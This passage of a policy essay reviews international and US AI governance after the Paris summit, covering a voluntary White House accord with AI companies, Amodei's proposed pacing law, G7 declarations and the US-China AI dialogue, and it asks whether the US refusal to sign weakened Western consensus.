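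On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. The letter is closer to Bletchley's aims than anything in the Paris statement, because the employees wanted governments to prepare together for a loss of control. But they were speaking for themselves, and no government signed.

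In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to a December Axios report, *AI leaders beg*. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman said, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

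Trump met leading executives at the White House on the day of that interview. He signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with the heads or senior officers of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its safety staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking other systems. Each also promised to hire an independent auditor to check these controls and to set up a board committee to read the results.

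The accord had no deadlines at first. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have a safety monitoring team and an external auditor, and should have announced a timetable for its technical controls.
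- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The accord still has no date by which the auditors must finish and no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, more modestly called it "a statement of principles", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on outside checks but weaker on limits, because its published terms set no maximum level of risk. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to do it.

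Kratsios attended the December meeting, ten months after complaining in New Delhi about "risk-focused" obsessions. The administration's attitude to frontier risk has therefore softened since Vance's speech, at least towards voluntary measures by American companies, but its attitude to law has changed less. The signatories accepted that it might make sense over time to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", but Trump promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger. Europe had dropped its own liability proposal 19 months earlier.

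Amodei then went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026. He proposed a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block dangerous training runs, and a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

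David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. Vance had made the same argument in Paris, which Tasioulas and colleagues summarise as a warning that large companies often ask for safety rules that would keep out new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since rich companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. It is less convincing as an objection to the waiting period, which would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The White House's position on legislation has barely changed since February 2025, but several of the largest companies now publicly disagree with it.

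### What have governments agreed since?

The G7 is the best place to look for a revived Western consensus, because eight of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration take part in it. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with G7 leaders at the Évian summit in June 2026. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

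The leaders adopted nine declarations. The one on protecting children online was the most specific about AI, according to Brookings. In it, the leaders said they wanted companies to design products for safety from the start, adapt chatbots to a user's age and help stop AI-generated images of child abuse. Elsewhere they discussed AI mainly in connection with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents. Ministers had updated the Hiroshima disclosure scheme for companies only the month before, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts. The leaders, including the United States, promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI, which was more than the Paris signatories had managed. But they did not take up joint testing or the thresholds left over from Seoul.

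The most specific arrangement the United States has made on AI risk is with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended starting with almost exactly this danger.

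Xi visited Washington in September, and the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed the talks and the channel but still called the technology artificial intelligence in its English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Bessent said the AI dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

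The channel could matter more than a summit declaration, because it gives officials a way to respond when a model causes trouble across a border. But the two governments have not explained what counts as an incident or how much each must tell the other. A few days after the visit, Trump told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent diplomats who wanted the US to lift its export controls. Those talks failed under Biden, so a second failure would not be evidence that the refusal in Paris did damage.

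The US government has also kept a form of early access to frontier models. Under the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Brookings points out that the order does not mention testing directly and gives no purpose for this access beyond deciding which models the order covers. At Bletchley, the US had planned to test models and share the results with other governments where it was safe, but the order does not repeat the plan to share results.

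Expert opinion has probably moved closer together. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July 2026 saw the International AI Safety Report and the first report from the UN's scientific panel converging on many of the same risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between two independent groups would be. Governments still have other priorities. More than 1,500 people and organisations answered a UN consultation before that month's Geneva dialogue, and governments were the only group to put building countries' own AI capacity first. Most other groups chose safety.

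Since Paris, governments have mostly agreed to talk about frontier risk, and in one case to contact each other when something goes wrong. Companies made the promises about audits and internal controls, as well as the most specific promises in President Macron's Paris Call. There is still no shared definition of severe risk, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul set out to write one.

### Did the refusal make later refusals cheaper?

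People who think the refusal did real damage can accept nearly all of this history. A consensus that several governments privately doubt can survive for years if none of them says so in public. The United States made its doubts impossible to ignore by refusing to sign, and it has far more influence over frontier AI than any other country. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 15% for China. If the country that hosts most of the leading companies will not sign even a mild text, other governments have little reason to work on a demanding one. They can also stay out of later agreements without attracting much attention.

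Parts of this argument are hard to dispute. Britain refused alongside the United States, and would have stood out more if it had refused alone. India very probably wrote its declaration with American objections in mind. If a government considered proposing thresholds and then dropped the idea, there would be no public record of it, so the damage could be larger than the evidence shows.

But few governments seem to have used the refusal as political cover. Five of the six countries that signed at Bletchley but not in Paris, including the US and Britain, signed in New Delhi. When the US voted against the members of the UN panel, only Paraguay voted with it. Washington also had little to lose by refusing, because Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office.

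China's plans are slightly better evidence that the refusal ended a Western consensus. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and a year later 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. An American withdrawal from global cooperation gives such a body more room. However, none of the 29 was Western, participants in the Brookings discussion thought the organisation was mostly for show, and China had been promoting its own plan for global AI governance since before the Bletchley summit.

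The small turnout for Macron's Paris Call may be the best evidence that the refusal ended a Western consensus. The Call dealt directly with the safety of advanced models, yet 24 of the 27 EU members did not join, including Germany, which had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Germany may have had practical reasons, such as too little time to consider the text. But if German officials decided that a safety agreement without the United States was not worth signing, the American refusal would have begun to affect countries that had never shared the American objections.
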